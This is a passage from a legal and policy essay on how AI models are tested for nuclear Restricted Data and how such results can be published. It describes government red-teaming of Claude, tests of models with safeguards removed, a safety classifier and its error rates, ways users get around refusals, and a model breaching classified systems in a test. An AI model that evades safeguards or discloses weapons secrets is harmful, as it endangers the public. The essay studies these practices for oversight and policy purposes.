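In exchange, the contractor can find out whether a transcript contains Restricted Data. Its own employees can become RD Derivative Classifiers if the agency's procedures provide for it and someone designates them in writing. If no guide covers a transcript, the agency can get a decision from the Director, which a private company has no right to demand. A cautious company might therefore prefer to work under the contract.

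It is less clear which agreements count. Part 1045 does not define "Government contract", but its definition of "contractor" includes grantees, licensees and anyone who has signed an agreement to perform under "a contract, license, or other agreement". An unpaid agreement to test models could fit that description. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed testing agreements with the government's AI Safety Institute in August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). It is sensible to read such an agreement as affecting only the information produced in the tests, because otherwise a company that volunteered to help the government would lose the Secretary's protection for everything its models wrote. A careful company would have the agreement specify which outputs it covers.

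### Three ways to run a test

| Who runs the test | Who may see the outputs | Who decides whether they are Restricted Data | What the developer gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleared staff on company systems | Anyone the company allows, unless the text is already Restricted Data | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary, if the information is private | Every output, but no authoritative grades |
| A third party under a government contract | Cleared people who need to know, if the text may be Restricted Data | An RD Derivative Classifier, or the Director if no guide applies | Whatever officials clear for uncleared people |
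| Government staff on a classified system | Cleared people who need to know | An RD Derivative Classifier, or the Director if no guide applies | Usually a summary that officials have cleared |

When a company runs the test itself, its staff write questions from public sources, put them to the model and mark the answers against a public key. The company may want to test a version without safeguards, because a refusal reveals little about what a model knows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes testing several such "helpful-only" versions for dangerous capabilities in general. For nuclear questions, such a version is the most informative to test, but it is also the most likely to write a real secret, and it would do so on computers that the Department of Energy has not approved. The company's staff can see every answer, but they cannot tell whether the answers to the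 hardest questions are right.

A third party with a government contract can use a classified answer key, but it has to decide where the model will run. If it sends a classified question to the developer's servers, it discloses the question to the developer. It could instead send only unclassified questions, copy the answers to an approved system and grade them there. The developer's logs would then hold the questions and answers but not the grades.

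This fails if one of the answers is Restricted Data. Leaving the answer in the developer's logs keeps a known secret on an unapproved computer, but asking the developer to delete that entry reveals which answer was right. The simplest solution is to agree before the test that the developer will delete the whole transcript, whatever the results. An evaluator with no government contract or agreement avoids these duties, but it has the same legal position as the developer's own staff and no access to a classified answer key.

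In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, independently test AI models for hacking ability. These centers already have government contracts and secure buildings, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. For tests of nuclear knowledge, the obvious candidates are the weapons laboratories, which contractors run for the Department of Energy and which already hold the classification guides and the answers.

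If the developer supplies a copy of the model, government staff can run the test on a classified system and ask classified questions, because the developer's own servers never receive the questions or answers. Part 1045 recommends putting Restricted Data in a separate classified addendum when that would simplify handling, so officials could write a short unclassified report for the developer and keep the transcripts in the addendum. A developer's employee with the right clearance and a need to know could read the addendum in an approved place but could not explain it to the uncleared engineers who have to fix the model.

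Government testing brings a new danger if the model is good at hacking. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". That was a deliberate test of the systems' defenses, but an agency questioning such a model about weapons should not run it on a network that also stores weapon designs.

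### Anthropic's tests with the NNSA

The best-known example of government testing is Anthropic's work with the NNSA, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after US nuclear weapons. Axios reported that NNSA staff began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. The pilot continued until February 2025 with a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services, and believed the pilot was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.

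Anthropic did not disclose the findings and may not have known many of them. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the company wrote that it did not run nuclear-knowledge tests itself and that the NNSA gave it only high-level metrics and guidance. One would expect this limit if detailed grades were classified.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that, after a year of testing, the NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's team use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, software that labels conversations as a spam filter labels email.

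Anthropic and the NNSA then had to check the classifier without exchanging secrets or users' conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial test cases (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

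This avoided the grading problem because officials were judging whether a conversation was harmful, not whether an answer was true. But the classifier cannot recognize Restricted Data. It may flag a user who asks how to build a bomb and gets nonsense in reply, and miss a correct secret that comes up in a conversation about metals. A company should therefore not treat the presence or absence of a flag as evidence of whether its log contains a nuclear secret.

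### How good the classifier is

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful test cases, flagged none of the benign ones and labeled 96.2 percent of all cases correctly. Because all the errors were missed harmful cases, these figures imply that about 73 percent of the cases were harmful. If there were 300 cases, about 220 were harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

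Eighty benign cases are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of innocent conversations would still have about a 9 percent chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Over 100,000 innocent conversations about nuclear subjects, it would produce about 3,000 false alarms. Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions was therefore stronger than its test could support.

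When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second program, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but the testers were writing deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful spy would avoid. The company gave no detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

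Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a more basic criticism to WIRED in October 2025. She argued that if the NNSA tested a model that had never been trained on sensitive nuclear material, a reassuring result might mean only that the model lacked the knowledge, and would not show that the NNSA's questions were thorough. She thought a classifier built on such an inconclusive result would be inadequate.

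Khlaaf is right that a model's failure is weak evidence of the test's quality. But the NNSA could still learn something useful, because the public was using the same models, and a model that lacks dangerous knowledge is safer whatever the reason. The indicators also came from officials who know how weapons work, so they need not have depended on what Claude got right. Khlaaf's criticism is stronger now that agents can work through long physics problems. A model can derive a secret that was not in its training data, so results from Claude 3 Sonnet are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Outsiders also cannot check whether the NNSA's indicators cover the right subjects.

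### Other developers and the government since 2025

Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. No other developer appears to have announced a nuclear classifier built with the NNSA. Anthropic has since given nuclear weapons less prominence in its public risk assessments. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers four categories of catastrophic risk, two of them about chemical and biological weapons and none about nuclear weapons. The company describes these categories as its priorities, not a complete list.

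The Trump administration has focused on hacking. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the president's order of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order creates no licensing requirement and does not mention nuclear weapons.

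A similar process for nuclear knowledge would meet part of Zhang and Henderson's request for a clear way to get models evaluated. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides which models cross the cyber threshold. The Department of Energy would have to decide which models cross a nuclear threshold, since no other agency can decide whether new information is Restricted Data.

The department now has more suitable computers than it did in 2024. The NNSA cloud that opened in June 2026 was the first authorized across the agency's sites to process Secret Restricted Data. It will support the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The announcement lists engineering, simulation and data analysis among the cloud's uses but does not mention testing commercial models. Any test that might produce Top Secret answers would need a different system.

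### Unclassified substitutes

A developer without the government's help can test related skills. The easiest method is to ask the model nuclear engineering questions that have published answers. This measures whether it has learned the textbook background, but a model can get every question right by remembering public facts and still be unable to solve an unpublished weapons problem.

In its December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI wrote that it had tested the model without using classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess specific steps in weapons development. It added that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Department of Energy.

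Developers also test whether a model refuses to discuss weapons. Refusals matter for a closed model, but testing for them doesn't measure the model's knowledge. A user who gets around the refusals, or who downloads an open model and retrains it, may still be able to get a great deal of weapons information from it.

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports results only for biology in its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Virology questions and tests of genetic engineering show little about a model's nuclear knowledge, such as whether it can simulate metal under extreme pressure. Anthropic also ran only automated tests for that release, because it considered the model a small improvement on one that outside partners had already tested.

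A harder physics problem from another field would be more informative. An evaluator could ask an agent to simulate a meteorite impact or the inside of a star, then check the result against published measurements. This would test whether the agent can choose equations, write a program and correct its mistakes over many hours. It would not show whether the agent knows which problems matter for a weapon, or whether it could manage without data from nuclear tests.

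The Department of Energy could run a cleaner test using information it is about to declassify. It could ask models to derive a result before releasing it, then publish the questions, answers and grades together. No model could have memorized the result from official publications, and the grades would be safe to share once the answer was public. But the department would choose only results it considered harmless, so the test might miss the kinds of knowledge that worry it most.

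Substitute tests were once most useful for showing that a model was not dangerous, because a model that could not solve ordinary reactor problems was unlikely to be able to design a weapon. A high score does not rule out that ability. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that ruling out dangerous capabilities was becoming harder, partly because the model was approaching or exceeding high scores on its early-warning tests. The company also had limited understanding of how a model might help a state's biological weapons program, partly because it lacked access to information. Both problems are probably worse for nuclear weapons, because the government classifies more of the subject and the developer cannot check the answers.

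## Publishing the results of nuclear tests of AI models

A company whose staff have never seen Restricted Data can publish a good deal about how its model performs on nuclear questions, because readers have no reason to think the company knows the right answers. An evaluator with access to Restricted Data can safely publish little more than a broad conclusion and the fact that a test took place. If that evaluator announces that a model got a weapons question right, anyone with access to the model can learn the answer by asking it the same question.

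### The no-comment rule

Section 1045.65 in the eCFR forbids people with access to Restricted Data to "confirm or expand upon" suspected Restricted Data in the open literature. They may not comment on whether the information is classified or accurate. The stated reason is that a comment can do more damage than the original publication.

Suppose three websites describe different solutions to a weapon design problem, and a foreign physicist cannot tell which is right. If a retired weapons designer calls one of them nonsense, he narrows the choice to two. If he freely discusses two but declines to discuss the third, he has probably revealed the answer. The only safe practice is to refuse to comment on any of them, true or false. Read literally, the rule doesn't require this for descriptions he knows to be false, because those are hardly suspected Restricted Data.

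Part 1045 does not define "open literature". An answer in a private chat has not been published, so the rule on commenting on open literature may not cover a remark about it. But if the model is public, thousands of people can get much the same answer, and an expert's comment on it reveals as much as a comment on a web page. Classification by association covers most of these cases, because the answer and the expert's grade together make a classified statement.

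Publishing a grade for a chatbot's answer could also have a lasting effect on whether the information stays secret. Officials consider declassifying leaked information when the disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible". A chatbot's unsupported answer doesn't meet that standard, but it would if a weapons laboratory graded it as correct.

### From the fact of a test to the transcripts

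The table sets out what an evaluator with access to Restricted Data might publish, from the least revealing to the most.

| What the evaluator publishes | What a reader could learn | Rules that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | That officials think the model is worth testing | Usually none in Part 1045, though an agency might classify the fact under the executive order |
| An overall judgment | Roughly how far to trust the model about weapons | The no-comment rule, if the judgment vouches for answers a reader can get |
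| A total score | How often the model is right | The no-comment rule and classification by association |
| A score for each topic | Which subjects the model gets right | The same rules, with more force |
| The questions | Which problems matter, and sometimes the possible answers | Review before release, classification by compilation |
| The transcripts | The answers, and which are correct if grades are attached | Review before release, and the Act's offenses |

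The fact of a test is seldom sensitive. An NNSA official discussed the agency's work with Anthropic on the record with Axios in 2024.

An overall judgment is safest to publish when it is reassuring, because "no serious concern" could mean that the model knows nothing or that it refuses to answer. From a finding of serious concern, a weapons program learns which model to question. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* calls this kind of risk an attention hazard, and the forum releases nuclear-related information only after experts have reviewed it. A one-line verdict can still be useful if readers know what it measures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for whether a model materially helps a non-expert plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack,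 compared with public tools alone. It notes that existing evaluations are hard to compare because they use different baselines and scoring rules. A common threshold would make a verdict more informative without adding any detail about weapons.

A model's total score can help a reader find the correct design of a device, even though the score contains no fact about the device. The earlier example of an imaginary device with 20 design decisions and two options for each allows 1,048,576 designs. A reader can ask a public model for all 20 choices but does not know whether to believe them. Suppose a weapons laboratory then publishes that the model gets 90 percent of such decisions right. If the model's errors are independent, there is about a 12 percent chance that all 20 choices are correct and an 87 percent chance that no more than three are wrong. Only 1,351 designs differ from the model's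 answer in three places or fewer, so the reader now has a short list to check.

This calculation assumes that the laboratory and the reader used the same model and asked it similar questions. The same 90 percent figure from an uncleared company would help the reader much less, because it would show only that the model's answers match published sources.

Publishing scores by topic is worse than publishing only an overall score. A model that scores 70 percent overall might be right about nearly everything in one subject and close to guessing in another, and readers can use the topic scores to judge which answers to believe.

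Officials may also withhold test questions that are not classified. Agencies must limit unclassified material containing topics from the Department of Energy's classification guides to people who need to know it, so a list of questions based on a guide might be unavailable to the public even if it is unclassified. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test, since later models could be trained on them.

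Publishing transcripts with the dangerous passages blacked out is a poor compromise. If a model gave three answers and an evaluator with a security clearance blacked out only one, readers could infer that the evaluator judged that answer correct. To avoid revealing this, the evaluator would have to withhold all three.

### Review before release

Under section 1045.125(b), "any person who generates or possesses" material that potentially contains Restricted Data must have the Department of Energy review it before releasing it to the public. The reviewer must be the Director of the Office of Classification or another department official authorized to conduct the review.

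Section 1045.125(b) probably covers an uncleared AI laboratory, since Part 1045, read literally, applies to private authors and companies. Section 1045.45(k) separately requires people with access to submit such material for review, so section 1045.125(b) would add very little if it covered only those people.

The department estimated that the rule would affect very few private entities, which is one reason to doubt that it meant to go so far. Another is that only people with access receive the training that explains the review requirement, and only agencies can apply for an exemption from the procedures. The regulation is also inconsistent about whom it covers. Section 1045.125(b) applies to anyone who "possesses" the material, but the section on the regulation's scope mentions only access and generation, so the rule might not apply to a reporter who receives someone else's transcript. A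 court might also reject the review requirement as a prior restraint.

Whether the requirement applies also depends largely on the word "potentially", for which Part 1045 sets no threshold. A model's total score on textbook questions could not plausibly be Restricted Data, but a company that wants to publish ten pages of its model's weapon design calculations should assume that the requirement applies.

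Objecting to a single passage would reveal to the company which one was sensitive, so officials may prefer to ask it to keep the whole transcript private. The company would have little recourse within the department, because only people with access to Restricted Data can formally challenge a classification. People without that access can propose declassification or go to court.

Government evaluators and their contractors can publish an unclassified report that stands alone and move the Restricted Data into a classified addendum, as section 1045.130(d) recommends when the public should see as much as possible. The public report must not reveal what is in the addendum, for example by referring to "the two questions that the model answered correctly".

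An ordinary AI company has nowhere to keep such an addendum lawfully, but it can use the same approach for sensitive material that isn't classified. Anthropic redacted the public version of its February 2026 Sabotage Risk Report, gave the full text to an internal team and planned to give it to some outside reviewers. It asks all these reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

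### What developers have reported

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 has a paragraph about nuclear risks, in which the company explained its reliance on the NNSA's tests. The 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has almost the same paragraph, and in that card Anthropic wrote, "We do not publish the results of these evaluations."

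The paragraph describes a partnership to test Anthropic's models in general. It does not state whether the NNSA tested the card's model, or whether the findings had changed in the months between the two cards. The Opus 4.6 card does include an overall judgment that current models do not substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program, which would include a nuclear one, but the detailed results that follow concern biology.

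Some of this secrecy is Anthropic's own choice. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic wrote that it withholds some sensitive thresholds and results for all CBRN weapons but shares its complete assessment with the outside partners who test its models.

Nuclear weapons appear less in Anthropic's more recent publications. The contents of the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 list chemical and biological evaluations but no nuclear ones. The card gives exact scores for biology, such as 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has three threat models: misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

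Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information together as one of four areas of risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers, records tests of nuclear and radiological capabilities against "Uplift Level 1", a threshold in Google's framework. A single finding on all CBRN weapons reveals less about a model's nuclear knowledge than a separate nuclear finding would.

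OpenAI published more about nuclear knowledge in its December 2024 system card for o1. One test had 222 multiple-choice questions on subjects ranging from reactor physics to "nuclear weapons design and physics", and OpenAI reported that o1 outperformed the older GPT-4o on it by 20 percent. Another 87 questions required expert knowledge and additional calculations. OpenAI acknowledged the limits of its unclassified tests but concluded from them that o1, with its safeguards, could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. The same figures would have been far more sensitive if a weapons laboratory had published them after grading the model against classified answers.

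### A published test of nuclear policy

Researchers can publish everything about a nuclear test of AI models if it avoids weapon design and has no correct answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models advise governments in 151 invented situations. Half were about whether to escalate a crisis, and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each model every prompt five times. They released the situations, the prompts and about 380,000 responses.

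In the crisis scenarios, the share of responses that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Seven of the eight models chose those options most often when advising North Korea. The models were inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts.

It would be absurd to treat these responses as Restricted Data, because a model's choice of action in an invented crisis reveals nothing secret about weapons or war plans, even though the countries are real. Read literally, however, the Act's definition could include thousands of them, since it covers "all data" on the "utilization of atomic weapons". The no-comment rule poses no problem. Military officers reviewed some of the scenarios and judged them all valid, which even an officer with access to Restricted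 Data could do without confirming a secret. The tradeoff for the benchmark's openness is that it does not show whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### State disclosure laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarize their risk assessments when they release new models. Those risks include expert-level help with making a nuclear weapon. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. Anthropic addresses the California requirements in a separate compliance framework, so the lack of a nuclear heading in its September card does not show that it ignored the subject.

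Neither law requires a company to publish a nuclear secret. California's SB 53 lets developers redact what they must to protect national security or comply with federal law, and the New York law also allows redactions that federal law requires. SB 53 excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, but the Atomic Energy Act has no such exclusion.

Redacting Restricted Data is still awkward under SB 53. A developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the concerns behind the redaction allow. Even a note that it removed "two paragraphs on weapon materials" might reveal too much. The developer must also keep the unredacted text for five years, and an ordinary AI company has no approved place to store Restricted Data. The easiest solution is to leave Restricted Data out of the document from the start.

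Incident reports should cause fewer problems. Developers must file them within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk, so a correct weapon detail that a chatbot wrote and nobody used would not normally qualify. If an incident involved nuclear information, California requires only a short, plain description, which the company could write without repeating the secret.

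Zhang and Henderson raise the broader objection that the Atomic Energy Act may preempt state rules about nuclear information. Federal law overrides conflicting state laws and sometimes excludes states from an entire field. Zhang and Henderson think the Act may exclude states from regulating the risks of nuclear information, partly because it has no savings clause, a provision that preserves other laws. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties caused with their models' help. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

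They overstate the point about savings clauses. Section 2279 of the Act preserves "other laws" alongside its offenses, although Congress may have meant only federal ones. Section 2021(k) disclaims any effect on state regulation of nuclear activities for purposes other than protection against radiation. The Supreme Court has also left the states some authority over nuclear activities. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), it held that the federal government controls nuclear safety but let California block new reactors for economic reasons. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it allowed state-law damages for a worker's contamination with plutonium.

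SB 1047 would have made companies pay for the harm they cause, much like the law in *Silkwood*. Zhang and Henderson's argument is much stronger against a state that tried to decide for itself which nuclear information is secret, or that ordered a company to publish such information. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do neither. If a court found their nuclear provisions preempted, the rules on other dangers, such as biological weapons, would probably remain in force.

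### The cost to outside scrutiny

Keeping nuclear results secret prevents the public scrutiny that published biology results allow. In one trial for the Opus 4.6 card, experts using the model to plan the reconstruction of a virus made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic disclosed that it had lowered the average below which it saw an important warning sign from 4.5 errors to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger. The result was above both thresholds, but outsiders can still see the change and argue about it. They would not know if the NNSA moved a similar threshold for nuclear knowledge.

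Test results can be hard to scrutinize even when they are not classified. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, some of which depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks.

The risk of publishing detailed nuclear results outweighs the benefit, because a foreign weapons program could use a weapons laboratory's grades immediately, while outsiders could not check them without knowing the secrets. But evaluators could disclose much more about the tests themselves, including which version of a model they tested, when and for how long they tested it, whether its safeguards were on, and one of a few fixed verdicts. Only the verdict would indicate how far to trust the model's answers. Anthropic's standard paragraph includes none of these items. Independent reviewers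 with clearances could read the classified addendum and state publicly whether the verdict was fair. Part 1045 gives some support to this approach, because it counts public discussion as a reason to release information and forbids officials to classify anything merely to avoid embarrassment.

An agency would need a consistent policy for publishing its verdicts. If it announced "no serious concern" about nine models and nothing about the tenth, readers would take its silence as a warning. It could promise to publish a verdict on every model it tests, but delay unfavorable ones until the developer has improved the safeguards. That would not work for a model whose weights are already public, since the developer cannot fix downloaded copies. A public warning would then mainly help weapons programs identify which model to download. The agency would do better to say nothing about such a model,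 as long as it also said nothing about harmless models with public weights.
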